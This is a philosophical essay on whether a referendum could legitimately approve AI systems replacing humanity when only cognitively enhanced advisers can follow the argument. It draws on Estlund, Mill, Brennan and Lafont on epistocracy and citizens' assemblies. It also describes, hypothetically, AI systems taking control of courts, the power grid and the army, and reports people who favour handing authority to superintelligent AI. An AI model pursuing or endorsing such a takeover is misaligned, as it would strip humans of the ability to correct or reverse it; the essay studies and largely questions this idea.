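# Democratic legitimacy when unenhanced citizens cannot follow enhanced reasoners' arguments

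## When citizens cannot follow the arguments behind a decision

Theories of democracy mostly assume that citizens could, with enough effort, follow the reasons for the decisions that bind them. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, calls this assumption cognitive comparability, meaning that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar minds. It would fail if drugs, implants or genetic changes enabled some people to reason far better than everyone else, and public decisions came to rest on arguments that only they could follow. The hardest case for democratic theory is such a decision about who should direct the future.

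Suppose a country appoints a panel of thirty people who have raised their memory and reasoning well above the present human range. The government asks them whether AI systems should replace humanity, and after two years all thirty answer yes. They publish the whole argument. The best unenhanced philosophers and mathematicians study it for a year, but none of them can follow it all the way through. The panel also publishes a twenty-page summary, which most people can read and many find persuasive, but warns that the considerations that decide the question were lost in shortening the argument. The government then holds a yes-or-no referendum.

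No such panel exists, though its conclusion has supporters. AI succession means that AI systems take over from humanity in directing the future. Samuel (2026), in *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, describes an invitation-only symposium in New York on building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label hides a larger group, who reject replacement by AI but want transformed or uploaded humans to supplant the biological species. An uploaded human would be an emulated mind, a working copy of a human brain run on a computer, which someone could speed up, copy and alter. Emulated minds could therefore be members of the panel as well as the successors it favors.

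The AI industry is already divided over a more limited transfer of power. Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of the AI developer Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The company answered that its chief executive has often argued for human control and that it trains its models not to undermine human oversight. Some philosophers would rather postpone the largest choices for a long reflection, a period in which humanity settles what it values before taking irreversible steps.

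### Legitimacy and authority

If the referendum passes, the state will begin to transfer the courts, the power grid and the army to AI systems, and some people will refuse to cooperate. The state has legitimacy if it may override them, and authority if they have a duty to give way. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) illustrates the distinction with taxes. A state lacks authority if its demand creates no duty to pay, and it acts illegitimately if it wrongs people by jailing them for not paying. Inferring that the panel may decide because it knows better would be what Estlund calls the expert/boss fallacy.

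Sociologists often use "legitimacy" differently, to mean the public's belief that its rulers have a right to rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces this usage to Max Weber. A landslide vote for the panel would be good evidence of legitimacy in Weber's sense, but it would not show whether the public's belief was justified.

In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit argues that a state's legitimacy gives its citizens a weaker duty than obedience. They may contest any law they think unjust, but they should do so within the system, through the ballot box, the courts, protest or civil disobedience. A yes vote would make even that duty harder to justify, because the decision might end the system in which citizens could contest it.

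### What three accounts of legitimacy would ask of the vote

On an instrumental account, a way of deciding is legitimate because of its results. The referendum would have to do better than the alternatives, including simply doing what the panel advises. One argument for large electorates, the Condorcet jury theorem, applies to choices between two options of which one is correct. If each voter is right more often than not, and voters judge independently, a majority is right even more often. With 10,001 voters who are each right 51 percent of the time, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time, but if each is right 49 percent of the time, the majority is right only about 2 percent of the time. People who cannot follow the argument have little idea whether they are right more than half the time. Nor would they judge independently if most of them took their view from the same panel.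 The majority would then be about as reliable as the panel, and an instrumentalist could save the cost of the vote. Yet, as Rost points out, the panel's claim to produce good results needs somebody who can check those results, and the public may be no better at that than at following the argument.

On a procedural account, a decision's legitimacy depends on the fairness of the process, whatever the outcome. In *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, Viehoff describes the common thought behind this view, that people value democracy for the equal say it gives them, even if it does not make the best decisions. If an equal say means one vote each and an honest count, the referendum easily meets the standard. Other proceduralists, who draw on Jürgen Habermas, also want those affected to understand what is going on and to contribute to it, and the referendum fails that standard even before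 voting begins. Estlund objects to the simpler version that if fairness were all that mattered, a coin toss would do as well, since it also gives everyone an equal chance of changing the result, even though that chance is zero. Defenders such as Thomas Christiano reply that only democracy publicly treats people as equals. The reply has some force here, because even voters who are guessing prevent the panel from deciding without them. It is less clear why their guess should bind the people who voted no.

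In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher prefers a mixed account of legitimacy, in which both process and results count, because the pure accounts have odd consequences. An account based only on results could excuse cruelty to witnesses if the cruelty made decisions more accurate, and one based only on procedure could excuse a process that clearly led to a bad decision, as long as it treated everyone with respect.

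Estlund's version of the mixed account is modeled on the jury. A proper verdict binds jailers and would-be vigilantes even when it is mistaken, partly because evidence, cross-examination and deliberation give trials an imperfect tendency to get the answer right. The referendum would need a similar tendency that people on both sides could recognize. But it looks more like a trial in which the decisive evidence is in a language that no juror knows and the prosecution supplies the translation. Those jurors have equal votes and may be conscientious, but their verdict lacks most of what makes an ordinary verdict worth respecting. Real jurors do rely on expert witnesses whose science they cannot follow. Their verdicts still merit respect partly because an opposing expert can challenge the testimony in front of them. When a panel is unanimous, the public hears no opposing expert.

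### Consenting, contesting and taking part

A citizen can agree to a decision, challenge it, or help to reason it out. In a working democracy, citizens can usually do all three, but they can lose the ability to do one and still be able to do the others.

Most people never consented to be governed by their state. Someone who argued against a new tax, lost the vote and then challenged the law in court has taken part in the reasoning and contested the result without consenting to the tax or to being governed.

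Contestation can fail even when people knowingly consented. Pettit gives the example of the slave contract in ancient Rome, which a foreigner might enter more or less voluntarily to live in the city. The foreigner could understand the contract, argue over its terms and accept it, yet still be in the master's power from then on. Pettit contrasts this with a friend who, at your request, holds your passport and returns it only at a week's notice. The friend can stop you from flying abroad this weekend, but on terms you set.

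In medicine, patients can be unable to participate in the reasoning behind a decision and still have other protections. A patient facing heart surgery seldom follows the surgeon's reasoning, but she can refuse the operation, ask for a second opinion or sue afterwards. On Estlund's view, the surgeon's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not from the surgeon's expertise.

Voters cannot follow the panel's reasoning, but they may still be able to consent to its decision, at least if they realize what they are agreeing to and nobody is threatening them. It is harder to say whether they can still contest it. *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (Pettit 2002) compares citizens to authors when they elect governments and to editors when they contest what governments do. Editors reject or amend some articles, make writers careful in advance, and share responsibility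 for whatever gets through, because they could have stopped it. All of this depends on their being able to recognize a bad article.

Unenhanced citizens could still show that panel members stood to gain from the result, or that the panel had refused to hear certain groups. An impartial court could act on either complaint, so both would meet Pettit's requirement that a challenge have some prospect of success. But nobody outside the panel could identify a faulty step in its argument, and an unenhanced court could not rule on the claim even if somebody did. The panel would also have no reason to fear that readers would find its mistakes, so it would need another reason to be as careful as writers are when they expect criticism.

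### Untrained readers, hidden reasons and reasons beyond reach

People fail to follow arguments for different reasons, which need different remedies. The most common reason is lack of training. Most readers fail to follow a 200-page court judgment, but Rost observes that a diligent enough reader could work through it because judge and citizen have the same kind of mind. Legal education solves this problem, and a lawyer who will answer questions partly solves it.

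A different obstacle is opacity, when people cannot inspect the reasoning because somebody keeps it secret or because they lack the tools to read it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, although its developer treated its workings as a trade secret. The court required written warnings about the program's limits. COMPAS is a simple statistical model that a trained reader could follow if the developer published it. Machine-learning systems can be opaque without any secrecy, because they derive their rules from large amounts of data and their programmers often cannot say exactly why they produce a given output. Better interpretation methods may eventually make some of these systems readable.

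Reasoning is incomprehensible when people could not follow it even with full access to it. Danaher calls this "opacity", but incomprehensibility and lack of access need separate names because disclosure fixes only lack of access. The philosophers who spent a year on the panel's argument had the text and the background knowledge that teaching can supply. They lacked the capacity to hold enough of the argument in mind at once, or perhaps to form some of its concepts, and only enhancing them would change that.

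Perhaps no argument is incomprehensible in this strict sense, since a valid argument breaks into small steps that a thousand people could divide up and check. That might be enough for a mathematical theorem, but it shows only that the conclusion follows from the premises. An argument for AI succession would need premises about what is worth having in the future, and no one can establish that those are true by checking the steps. Incomprehensibility is probably a matter of degree, and step-by-step checking would reduce it most where the premises are least disputed.

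The summary does not close the gap either. Danaher describes Amazon warehouses in which an algorithm puts goods wherever there is shelf space and then plots the workers' routes. The workers understand that the purpose is efficiency, though no human could keep track of the shelves. Danaher argues that this general understanding is not enough when the state coerces people, who must be able to scrutinize the factors that lead the system to its answers, even if they need not know every detail. Readers of the twenty pages are roughly in the workers' position, but they have more difficulty judging the result. Workers can tell that a warehouse is efficient if orders are filled on time, while readers who cannot follow the argument will find it hard to tell whether it is profound or an elaborate mistake.

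### A mistake with no next election

Democracies often make bad decisions, and voters tolerate this partly because they can vote a government out. According to Pettit, the need to seek re-election helps hold representatives to the programs people endorsed. When citizens have given someone power they could not closely supervise, they have often insisted on a time limit. Roman dictators, for example, were appointed to deal with emergencies and served for at most six months.

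AI succession would remove that safeguard. Once AI systems controlled the institutions through which people reverse decisions, a later majority that wanted to return humans to power would have only the power the AI systems chose to give it. Irreversibility also removes the usual way to judge advisers whose arguments one cannot follow, which is to check how their earlier advice turned out. The panel can have no record on succession, however good its record may be on tax policy or epidemics, and by the time evidence arrived nobody could act on it.

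A yes vote in the referendum would settle the question permanently, while a no vote would leave it open, though delay might do harm of its own. If the government can hold another vote after every no, an eventual yes becomes more likely. A proposal with a 10 percent chance of passing in any one year has about an 88 percent chance of passing at least once in twenty years, if the votes are independent. Letting a single majority decide is harmless enough for a budget, but here it would heavily favor the irreversible option.

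### When participation is a formality

Participation is a formality when it cannot change the outcome, or when it only repeats what the stronger reasoners concluded. Either condition is enough.

Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, recounts a conversation with an employee of a large AI lab who expected a benevolent AI to end up ruling humanity and spoke as if others had already settled the matter. If the matter really were settled, a referendum would be a formality, however freely people voted. One can test for this by asking whether a "no" vote would stop the transfer of power, and who would be able to stop it.

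A binding vote can be a formality too. Suppose the panel had reached the opposite conclusion and published an equally long argument for it. If the public would then have voted no by the same margin, its vote only repeated the panel's judgment. But voters can defer to the panel about what would happen and still decide for themselves whether they want it. A voter might accept everything the panel says about what AI succession would bring and still vote no because she does not want a future without people, much as a patient may believe the surgeon's prognosis and decline the operation. However, the panel may also argue, for reasons she cannot follow, that she is wrong to have that preference.

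## Extra votes for the educated

A country could give its better reasoners more votes instead of asking the whole public to vote on advice that few can follow. John Stuart Mill made the best-known proposal of this kind in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He wanted almost every adult to have a vote and the better educated to have two or more. This scheme, called plural voting, is a mild form of epistocracy. Estlund's *Why Not Epistocracy* treats it as probably the strongest version, because everyone keeps a say and it needs only the modest premise that education helps people vote well.

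### Mill's proposal and its limit

Mill expected manual laborers to form the majority under universal suffrage, and he feared that they would know too little about politics and would make laws to benefit their own class. But he did not want to exclude them from voting. He argued that deciding a man's fate without consulting him degrades him, whether or not he notices, and that even well-meaning rulers neglect people who have no vote. He also thought that people without a vote have little reason to follow politics, and compared them to the audience in a courtroom, who watch while the lawyers address the jury. He would have denied the vote mainly to adults who could not read, write and do simple arithmetic, who paid no taxes, or who lived on poor relief.

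He thought everyone else should have a voice, but not an equal one. If two people with a joint interest disagree, one has to give way, and he saw no reason why it should be the wiser one. He applied this only to shared concerns. In a matter that affects one person alone, that person may follow his own opinion, even if someone else is much wiser.

Mill needed a way to find out who was wiser. He rejected wealth as a test, except as a stopgap, because it depends too much on luck. He would have preferred a trustworthy general examination system. Until one existed, he proposed using academic degrees and occupations, because a foreman is usually more intelligent than an ordinary laborer, and a banker more than a tradesman. Anyone, however poor, could take a voluntary examination to earn the extra votes. He also thought that people with one vote had to be able to understand why others had more and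 see that this was just.

Mill did not much mind how many votes the educated had, but he set an absolute limit that the people with extra votes, or the class they mostly came from, must never be able to outvote everyone else. If 30 of 100 citizens hold three votes each and the other 70 hold one, the 30 cast 90 of the 160 votes and win even if all 70 oppose them, which breaks Mill's limit. With two votes each, they cast 60 of 130, and the 70 can still defeat them. In general, if a share *p* of the citizens hold *v* votes each and the rest hold one, *pv* may not exceed 1 − *p*. Even two votes each would break the limit if more than a third of voters qualified for them.

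The limit is weaker than it looks. When the 30 have two votes each, they need only 6 of the other 70 to reach 66 votes, a majority of 130. In an electorate of 30 million, the thirty members of the enhanced panel could hold 999,999 votes each without breaking the rule, and if they voted together they would win with the support of one other citizen. That would defeat the rule's purpose, since Mill wanted every class to be "strong enough to make reason prevail, but not strong enough to prevail against reason."

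Mill called equal voting wrong in principle, and said he would defend extra votes for the educated even if the best hopes for equal suffrage came true. His words support *The Place of Plural Voting in Mill's Conception of Representative Government* (2015), which argues against the many interpreters who regard plural voting as a temporary measure to ease the transition to universal suffrage.

### From knowing better to ruling

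Estlund reconstructs the general argument for epistocracy in three steps: some political decisions are better than others, whatever the voters think of them; some people know better than others which decisions these are; and those people should therefore rule. He accepts the first step, since anyone who calls sex discrimination unjust already believes that some political questions have true answers. He also accepts the second, because we all think that some fellow citizens judge such questions very badly.

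Estlund rejects the move from knowledge to power, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy. Knowing what the government should do does not settle who should govern, and one can always ask an expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, gives the example of a nutritionist, who might know exactly which diet would do you good but has no right to force you to follow it.

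Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, is not sure that inferring authority from superior knowledge is strictly a fallacy. An epistocrat may hold, as a moral premise, that superior knowledge gives people authority. Her argument is then valid, and her opponents have to show that the premise is false.

Estlund argues against the premise that knowledge entitles people to rule by considering those who do not recognize the expert. Suppose that one religion is true and that its followers therefore know best what the law should be. Under the premise, these believers could rule over everyone who honestly but mistakenly doubted their faith. Estlund thinks the doubters keep their right to object, even though they are wrong.

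### Objections that count even when they are mistaken

Estlund's general rule, the qualified acceptability requirement, is that nobody may hold power over others without a justification acceptable to every qualified point of view. A view does not have to be true to be qualified. Atheists may object to laws based only on Catholic doctrine, even if the pope does know God's will. But some objections carry no weight, such as a Nazi's objection to racial equality or a man's complaint that the constitution does not make him king. Estlund gives no complete account of what disqualifies a view, which his critics emphasize.

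When he turns to Mill, he grants that a well-educated population tends to govern itself more wisely, and that no reasonable person could deny it. This seems to commit him to extra votes for whoever is well educated now. His reply, the demographic objection, is that educated people may be more likely than others to have traits that damage their judgment enough to cancel the benefit of their education. If the people who sought education were more racist than others, and remained so afterwards, giving them more votes could make decisions worse, even though education had improved every one of them.

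The objection applies even if voters are unselfish, because people who honestly try to serve the common good still see some problems more clearly than others, depending on their race, class and sex. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 banned the literacy tests that had kept poor Black citizens in the American South from voting. Most people objected to the tests because they were unfair. On Estlund's view, one could also object that the tests made the electorate less wise, because literacy in that time and place was correlated with being white.

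Mill's defenders could try to correct the sample by giving extra votes only to a group of graduates who match the population in race, class and sex. If a critic noticed that the group contained too few members of some religion, the defenders could correct for that too. But they could not easily correct for prejudices that no survey would detect, which Estlund calls latent features. Nor could they correct for a defect that nobody has thought of. Estlund imagines, for example, that highly educated people are more sexually frustrated than others and therefore govern in an irrationally puritanical way. A critic who says only that some such defect may exist is appealing to what Estlund calls conjectural features. Given the history of governments that gave some citizens more power than others, he thinks this suspicion need not be crazy or malicious, so he counts it as enough to block the scheme.

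Estlund claims only that someone could reasonably suspect that the educated vote worse, not that they do. His argument therefore depends almost entirely on how much evidence a suspicion needs to be reasonable, and he requires very little.

### Whether equal votes would pass the same test

Mulligan, in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, replies that a standard this low would rule out democracy too. He proposes a "viability constraint": an objection to one form of government is unsound if it works equally well against every plausible alternative. He then applies the demographic objection to equal voting. By the jury theorem, an electorate of more than 2,633 people who are each right 52 percent of the time is more likely to be right than a despot who is right 98 percent of the time. But a reasonable person could suspect that voters share biases that cancel this advantage.

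Mulligan has evidence for the suspicion, whereas he thinks Estlund has none. The economist Bryan Caplan found that ordinary voters underestimate the benefits of markets, of dealings with foreigners and of saving labor, and are too gloomy about the economy. Several studies also found that racial prejudice lost Barack Obama a significant number of votes in 2008. Mulligan concludes that an objection needs at least some evidence to be reasonable, not that democracy is illegitimate. This requirement would exclude conjectures about defects nobody can name.

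Lippert-Rasmussen reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. A voting system has to be either equal or unequal, so nobody can fairly reject one kind for unknown defects that the other is just as likely to have. He adds that traits associated with education could improve people's judgment as well as damage it. If psychological surveys showed that educated people were much less prejudiced than others, the demographic objection would become an argument for giving them more votes.

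Estlund, whom Mulligan quotes, answers that unequal voting needs more justification than equal voting. Majorities rule minorities too, but only in one decision at a time, whereas extra votes put some people under the rule of others formally and permanently. Without a further justification, nobody should have this additional power. Mulligan objects that by this reasoning the default would be no government at all, not democracy. He adds that citizens of democracies already live under officials whom they did not elect and can barely control.

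The answer may work against Mulligan, but it changes the argument. If a permanent ranking of citizens needs special justification, then something is wrong with the ranking itself, apart from any doubt about who knows better. Estlund partly concedes this when he admits that his argument would equally block extra votes given to rural people or victims of injustice for their special insight, and that defending strictly equal votes would require an appeal to something else, such as fairness or equal respect.

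### A right to competent voters

Brennan accepts the qualified acceptability requirement and still prefers epistocracy. He argues only that incompetent people should not rule, not that experts should. If a jury ignored the evidence, relied on a conspiracy theory or convicted a man for being a Muslim, the state would act unjustly by enforcing the verdict, even if it happened to be correct. From this Brennan infers a competence principle, that it is unjust to take people's lives, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, because of a decision that is incompetent or morally unreasonable, or that was made by incompetent or morally unreasonable people. Elections can have all these effects, and the losers cannot opt out. He therefore suggests restricting the vote to people who pass an exam on basic social science and the candidates.

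Brennan concedes that reasonable people would object to any such exam. A woman who knows nothing about the candidates but votes as her well-informed sister advises might be a competent voter and still fail. But democracies already deny the vote to 17-year-olds, some of whom would use it better than many adults, and Brennan regards this as a minor injustice. He argues that an exam would be about as unjust as a voting age, and less unjust than universal suffrage, which he considers about as unjust as enforcing the verdicts of incompetent juries.

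The comparison with a voting age makes the exam seem fairer than it is. Everyone who lives long enough reaches the voting age, so the rule treats people alike over a lifetime. Brennan expects that nearly anyone who makes the effort would pass his exam, but some people would have to work much harder than others. He also admits that a governing party might write the questions to exclude its opponents' supporters, and that nobody knows whether exams would improve decisions. He suggests trying an exam first in one relatively uncorrupt American state, such as New Hampshire.

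Epistocracy could also vary by subject. Lippert-Rasmussen imagines referendums in which judges' votes count for more on criminal justice and teachers' on schools. Everyone might then have extra power over something, which makes the arrangement look less like rule by an elite. By the same reasoning, a country could keep equal votes for ordinary politics and give its enhanced reasoners extra votes only on AI succession.

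### How people come to be well informed

Mill's degrees and Brennan's exam both select people who have chosen to learn, or had the chance to. In *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, Ingham and Wiens argue that knowledgeable people may vote worse than others even if knowledge improves everyone's voting, because whatever led them to acquire knowledge may also have made them worse voters. They compare this to statins, which reduce the risk of heart disease. People who take statins may still have a higher average risk than people who do not, because those already in danger are the most likely to take them.

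Some invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose that studying for an exam raises anyone's chance of voting correctly by 5 percentage points, and that the people who study would otherwise have been right 50 percent of the time, while everyone else is right 58 percent. Those who pass are then right 55 percent of the time, less often than the people the exam excludes, even though studying has helped every one of them.

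Ingham and Wiens give reasons why the gap might run in this direction. A single vote almost never decides an election, so most people have little incentive to study politics. Some of those who do study it already hold strong opinions and enjoy finding facts that support them, and an exam would favor these partisans. The gap could also arise even if the people who pass are not biased. Members of a racial minority might distrust a party because of its racist past, and this might lead them to the right choice in the current election. If members of that minority had fewer chances to go to university, an exam would exclude some of these correct votes.

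Ingham and Wiens conclude that nobody has good reason to think the educated vote better, though they do not conclude that the educated vote worse. To find out, one would have to know which votes were correct, and people usually disagree about that. This makes politics different from engineering. Engineers may well differ from the public in race, sex and income, but these differences probably have little effect on which of two bridge designs they choose, and officials can exclude anyone with a conflict of interest.

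Choosing voters at random would avoid the problem. The political theorist Claudio López-Guerra proposed selecting a group of citizens this way before each election, preparing them for it and letting only them vote. If everyone chosen took part, they would differ from the public only in what they had learned. A less secure, statistical alternative uses surveys to estimate how a population with the same mix of races, classes and sexes would vote if everyone knew the basic facts. As Ingham and Wiens point out, the estimate could still be wrong if well-informed people differ from others in ways the surveys do not measure, such as ambition or personality.

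### Equality between voters

Viehoff's argument against giving experts authority would hold even if everyone agreed who the experts were. He argues that people who live together as equals should not have unequal power over how they deal with one another. Two friends planning a holiday may both know that one is the better planner. She can give advice, and the other would often be wise to take it, but they would no longer be on equal terms if she always had the final word. Viehoff thinks democratic decisions bind people because following them lets people settle common questions without some ruling over the rest. Joseph Raz, by contrast, allows that people can have a duty to obey an authority simply because obeying it helps them do what they already have reason to do.

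Estlund (2019), in *Epistocratic Paternalism*, doubts that democracy frees anyone from subjection, since each voter remains subject to all the others. Democracy instead offers symmetry, meaning that no one has legal power over another person that the other lacks over them. Extra votes would destroy this symmetry even if their holders had to obey the same laws as everyone else. Estlund asks how strong a right to symmetry would be, if people have one.

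Estlund compares it with the right against paternalism. Adults may generally make their own mistakes, even if somebody else would choose better for them. Children are an exception, because they lack the competence to make some decisions and their mistakes can be serious. He calls this exception the competence gap proviso. It requires both a gap in competence and that the less competent person fall below some threshold, so nobody may take over a reasonably competent adult's decisions merely because he is even more competent.

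Estlund thinks it plausible that the right to symmetry has a similar exception. Democracies deny children the vote, so their supporters already accept a threshold and have to explain why it should not be higher. The voter's claim is in one respect weaker than the claim against paternalism, because a vote is power over other people as well as oneself. But it may also be harder to override. Voters still have equal power over one another when a democracy passes a paternalistic law, such as a drug ban, so people who accept such laws have not accepted any exception to symmetry.

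Estlund leaves the question open, but he insists that defenders of equality say how much injustice they would tolerate to preserve it. He puts the same challenge to himself, asking why, if the true experts would make much more just laws, it should matter so much that some reasonable but mistaken people reject them.

### Voters whose superiority nobody could deny

Suppose the enhanced panel took the place of Mill's graduates. Its members beat the best unenhanced people by a wide margin on every test of memory, mathematics and forecasting, and no reasonable person denies it.

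The qualified acceptability requirement would then protect unenhanced voters much less. Brennan notes that, given indisputable evidence that an exam identified the competent, no reasonable person could object to it, so it would meet the requirement. The demographic objection would weaken too, because a hidden bias could easily cancel the small advantage that a university degree gives a voter but would have to be very large to cancel the panel's.

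Lippert-Rasmussen asks whether a view is "qualified" because it meets a fixed standard or because it compares well with the other views people hold. Estlund does not say which he means. If the test is comparative, a sensible objection could stop counting merely because someone else had a much better view. Only a fixed standard would protect unenhanced people from losing their standing to object when they themselves had not changed.

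However, the tests would show only that the panel's members reason better. They could not show that members would vote correctly, since no test covers whether a future without humans would be good. Ingham and Wiens's argument therefore still applies, and how people came to be enhanced would matter a great deal. Volunteers might be unusually dissatisfied with ordinary human life, and so more willing to see it end. If the members were emulated minds, they might all be copies of one or two people. A government could reduce the problem by choosing people for enhancement at random, though some would refuse. Even then, the treatment might change people's values as well as their reasoning, and outsiders could not easily tell whether a change in values was an insight or a side effect.

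Mulligan's and Lippert-Rasmussen's replies are also somewhat weaker on this question. Both assume that people have to choose some system of government, so an objection that applies to every system must be a bad one. But nobody has to choose a successor to humanity this year. If there are reasonable objections both to letting the panel decide and to letting voters decide when they cannot follow the panel's reasoning, humans can remain in charge, though the delay may do harm.

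Under Brennan's competence principle, similarly, voters who cannot follow the argument are arguably incompetent to decide this question, however well they choose governments, so it would be unjust to enforce their yes vote on those who voted no. The principle would not put the panel in charge either, since Brennan uses it only to disqualify people. In practice, though, an exam that tested whether voters understood the argument would leave the panel as the only voters. Nobody else could pass it, however hard they studied, so Brennan could not reply that the people it excluded only had to work harder. The exam would also fail Mill's condition that the poorest person must be able to earn the extra votes, unless everyone had access to enhancement. A country also could not try AI succession in one state first and extend it if it worked.

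Aristotle argued against rule by the wisest few, saying that they would decide better still if they consulted others, just as several good students working together would beat the best of them on a test. But Aristotle allowed, Estlund reports, that one person might be so much wiser than the others that consulting them would do more harm than good, and he thought it ridiculous for the others to claim authority over such a person. Estlund adds that even when consultation helps, that is a reason to hear people's views but not necessarily to give them votes. The panel could learn things it might not know from unenhanced people, such as how they would feel about being replaced, without giving them votes.

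Lippert-Rasmussen's own argument against epistocracy does not depend on doubt about who the experts are. People may work harder to carry out a decision they helped make. The best policy that experts can get people to carry out may therefore be worse than a second-best policy that voters choose and support. This argument would protect unenhanced voters as long as the government needed their cooperation, but very little once AI systems could run the courts, the power grid and the army by themselves.

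Viehoff's objection applies however clear the panel's superiority becomes, because power over other people is just as unequal when the stronger party is wiser. But a large gap may reduce the objection's weight. If Estlund's threshold is the competence that an adult needs for ordinary life and ordinary politics, enhancing some people does not push anyone else below it. But the threshold may depend on the decision, as it does for a twelve-year-old who may choose her clothes but not her cancer treatment. Most adults could then be competent to vote on taxes but not on AI succession. This seems closer to how people judge competence, and it makes it harder to argue that equality alone would keep the decision with the public. The comparison with children is imperfect, because parents usually decide for someone who will one day take over the decision, and unenhanced adults would not grow into enhanced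 ones.

Equality is also a reason against what the panel recommends. A referendum with one vote each would give voters equal power, but a yes vote would give AI systems power over people who had no such power over them. Anyone who opposes extra votes for the panel because they are unequal would have to explain why a majority may subject everyone, including those who voted no, to that unequal power.

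## Citizens' assemblies whose conclusions others take on trust

A government that trusts neither experts nor uninformed voters to settle an issue can convene a citizens' assembly. It picks people at random, usually adjusting the draw so that the group matches the population in traits such as age, sex and region. The members read balanced briefing papers, question experts, discuss the issue with the help of trained moderators and then vote on recommendations. Some last only a weekend, while Canadian assemblies on electoral reform took about a year. Nearly all assemblies are advisory, but some political theorists want to let them make binding decisions.

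Assembly members start out as a fair sample of the public, but they end up knowing much more than the public does, and many change their minds. Everyone else then has to decide how far to trust them. The gap in knowledge between members and the public is a small, real example of the gap between the enhanced panel and voters, but it is much easier to close because the members' neighbors could learn the same things in the same number of weekends. Any good objection to trusting an assembly's conclusions therefore applies more strongly to the panel's.

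### Lafont's case against binding assemblies

Supporters value assemblies for the quality of their discussions and their resemblance to the public. In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, the philosopher Lafont (2017) compares the discussion to a filter and the random sample to a mirror. She argues that neither can justify giving assemblies binding power.

If an assembly should decide because it decides well, it is hard to see why its members should be a random sample. Specialists would know more, foreigners might add useful perspectives, and excluding people likely to be biased, as courts do with jurors, might make the result fairer. The argument also counts against elections, because if uninformed opinion deserves no special weight, assemblies should choose the government too.

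The other possible reason for trusting the members is that they are like everyone else. As ordinary people, they probably have no hidden agenda, but they cannot share everyone's values, because a representative sample of a divided country is itself divided. Someone who trusts Planned Parenthood on women's health cannot also trust the Pro-Life Action League, and an assembly is likely to contain supporters of both. The members who lost the final vote studied the same evidence for as long as those who won it, so a citizen who stayed at home cannot assume that she would have joined the majority. And the more the members' opinions change, the less they resemble the public's.

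Lafont calls deference blind when a person accepts a decision without any reason to expect that she would have made the same one if she had thought about it with the relevant information. *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (Lafont 2020), her reply to critics, gives the example of a voter who chooses between candidates by tossing a coin. Ignorance alone does not make deference blind, since someone who knows nothing about pension law can sensibly follow a party that shares her aims. A good reason for deferring does not always prevent blindness either, because a citizen may have excellent grounds for thinking an assembly wiser than she is and still have no idea whether its decision will fit her interests and values.

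This matters to Lafont because political argument, unlike scientific argument, must also justify conclusions to the people they are forced on. Scientists only want to find out what is true, so they may ignore a theory that others refuted long ago. Lafont holds that everyone subject to a law has an equal right to be one of its authors, so those who make it owe the others reasons that they could reasonably accept. These reasons must address the others' actual views, however wrongheaded they seem. Citizens may still be outvoted, and a mistaken decision can be legitimate. But convincing the hundred members of an assembly does not give the millions outside it the reasons they are owed.

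Lafont, in *Sticking to the Long Road of Participatory Democracy*, imagines a country that leaves most decisions to many randomly chosen groups whose members change often. Nobody would dominate anybody else, and the decisions might be excellent. Yet citizens would be alienated from their laws if they could not tell whether the laws rested on reasons they could endorse. On her view, the freedom from domination that Pettit wants is not enough for self-government.

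Lafont also doubts that such shortcuts work. Pettit worries that after a horrific crime politicians will win votes by demanding harsher sentences that do no good, so he proposes that a commission of experts and citizens oversee sentencing. Lafont replies that politicians could hardly bring back the death penalty in Europe, because most Europeans have made up their minds against it. She argues that a commission that informed only its own members would leave the public as easy to inflame as before. But the example may count against her. When France abolished the death penalty in 1981, polls showed that most French people wanted to keep it, and public opinion settled only afterwards.

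Lafont would rather use assemblies to start public debate than to settle it. If an informed sample of the public comes to agree with a minority, the minority can use that result to make the majority reconsider.

### Replies to Lafont

Lafont's claim that an assembly's decision could go either way, for all a citizen knows, seems too strong. Suppose 70 of 100 randomly chosen members end up supporting a proposal. There is roughly a 70 percent chance that a citizen who knows of nothing that sets her apart from the average would have supported it too. That gives her some reason to expect agreement, and by Lafont's definition, having any such reason means she is not deferring blindly. But a devout member of a small church knows that she is unusual, so she can infer little about her own view from the figure.

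The political theorist Robert Goodin describes a citizen who accepts majority rule because of a proof that, under certain conditions, it gives each person her way more often than any other rule. Lafont similarly concedes to him that this citizen is not deferring blindly. But she disagrees with Jane Mansbridge, who seems to think that deference is not blind as long as citizens authorized the body they defer to and can revoke its power. Lafont answers that people who authorize a dictator do not live in a democracy just because they may change their minds later.

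André Bächtiger and Saskia Goldberg defend a compromise they call semi-blind deference. Citizens have too little time to study every issue, so they may use an assembly's recommendation as a shortcut. How much further they should look depends on the kind of issue, the strength of their own opinion, whether the recommendation agrees with it, and the size of the assembly's majority. Assemblies are most useful on technically complex or long-term issues, on matters such as electoral rules in which politicians have a personal stake, and on deadlocked questions, as abortion was in Ireland. They are of little use to people who already hold strong views.

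If 70 percent of an assembly agrees with what a citizen already tended to think, she may accept the recommendation without looking further. If the same majority contradicts her, she should consult other sources and find out why the members disagreed with her. Someone with no opinion should usually consult other sources too, although a person who mainly wants public-spirited compromises may follow the assembly almost blindly. A majority of only 52 percent is a sign that a citizen should study the issue herself.

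Lafont finds most of this advice sensible and denies that it involves blind deference, because the citizen either follows her own opinion or examines the arguments. She objects to the passive citizen who has no opinion and votes as the assembly recommends. If enough people did this, a proposal that would have won 65 percent of the vote might win 80 percent. Its opponents would then seem to face overwhelming public conviction that did not exist.

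The compromise depends on citizens being able to examine a panel's reasons when its recommendation surprises them. AI succession is a complex, long-term issue and the panel was unanimous, and both facts would count in favor of trusting it. But its recommendation contradicts what many people believe, so they ought to examine its reasons, which they cannot do.

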